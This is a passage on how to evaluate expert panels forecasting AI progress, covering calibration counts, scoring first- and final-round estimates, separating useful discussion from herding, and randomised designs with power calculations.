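Once several questions have resolved, an organiser can count how many outcomes fell inside the panel's ranges. About half should fall inside 50% ranges. With ten independent questions, a calibrated panel will have two or fewer outcomes inside its ranges about 5% of the time, so a count must be very low to suggest that the ranges were too narrow. With 40 questions, the count will usually be between 14 and 26.

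Misses above and below the range should be counted separately. If there are misses on both sides, the ranges are too narrow. If nearly all are above, the panel is underestimating progress, and wider ranges would hide the underestimate without correcting it. The count should use ranges that describe uncertainty about the outcome, such as the middle half of the pooled distribution, rather than the spread of the experts' medians.

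### Scoring both rounds

To find out whether discussion helped, the organiser has to keep the first-round estimates and score them by the same rule as the final ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants in the tournament gave their own forecasts before joining a group, so the tournament collected the estimates needed for this comparison.

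Suppose a panel forecasts 20 benchmark scores. Before discussion, the experts' answers to a typical question have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the panel's combined forecast is off by 10 points. Discussion halves the standard deviation to 6 points, but the combined forecast's error could shrink, stay the same or grow.

| | Spread | Error of combined forecast | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
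| First round | 12 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Final round, experts shared useful facts | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Final round, experts only moved closer | 6 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Final round, experts followed a wrong answer | 6 | 12 | 2.00 |

The panelists herd in all three final rounds. This does no harm in the first, because error falls as fast as spread. In the other two, the panel looks twice as sure but is no more accurate. The test has to use the error of the combined forecast, because individual errors can shrink without the combined forecast improving.

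The organiser can also count how often the combined forecast moved towards the outcome after discussion. If discussion had no effect on accuracy, the forecast would move towards the outcome on about half the questions, and would do so on 15 or more out of 20 only 2% of the time. The organiser can then score the point halfway between the first and final forecasts. If this midpoint scores better than both across many questions, the experts were right to move but moved too far.

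This scoring does not separate the effect of discussion from that of time passing. If a laboratory releases a strong new model between the rounds, final estimates will improve whether or not the panelists have talked.

### A randomised comparison

Random assignment solves that problem. The organiser collects first estimates from everyone, then randomly divides the experts into two halves and gives both the same reading and deadline. One half discusses the odd-numbered questions in small groups and reconsiders the even-numbered ones alone. The other half does the reverse. Suppose the final squared errors are as follows.

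| | Odd-numbered questions | Even-numbered questions |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the panel | 0.24 (discussed) | 0.15 (alone) |
| Second half of the panel | 0.26 (alone) | 0.14 (discussed) |

Discussion lowered the error by 0.02 on the odd-numbered questions and by 0.01 on the even-numbered ones, or 0.015 on average. The odd-numbered questions were harder, so looking only at the first half of the panel would make discussion appear to raise the error by 0.09. A third condition, in which experts see each other's numbers but not their reasons, would show whether hearing the arguments improves forecasts more than seeing the numbers alone.

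The Good Judgment Project randomised volunteers to work in teams or alone, but it tested them on geopolitical questions. The 2023 project on AI risk that Hadshar summarises had no comparison group. LEAP's 339 experts would be enough for a randomised test on AI, but finding enough questions is harder. If the benefit of discussion varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10, it takes about 180 independent questions for an average benefit of 0.015 to reach twice its standard error. When Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the best forecasting bot on 96 questions, the professionals did better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). A panel on AI that resolves a dozen linked benchmark questions a year would need many years to detect an effect as small as 0.015, though it could detect much sooner if discussion was making forecasts much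 worse.
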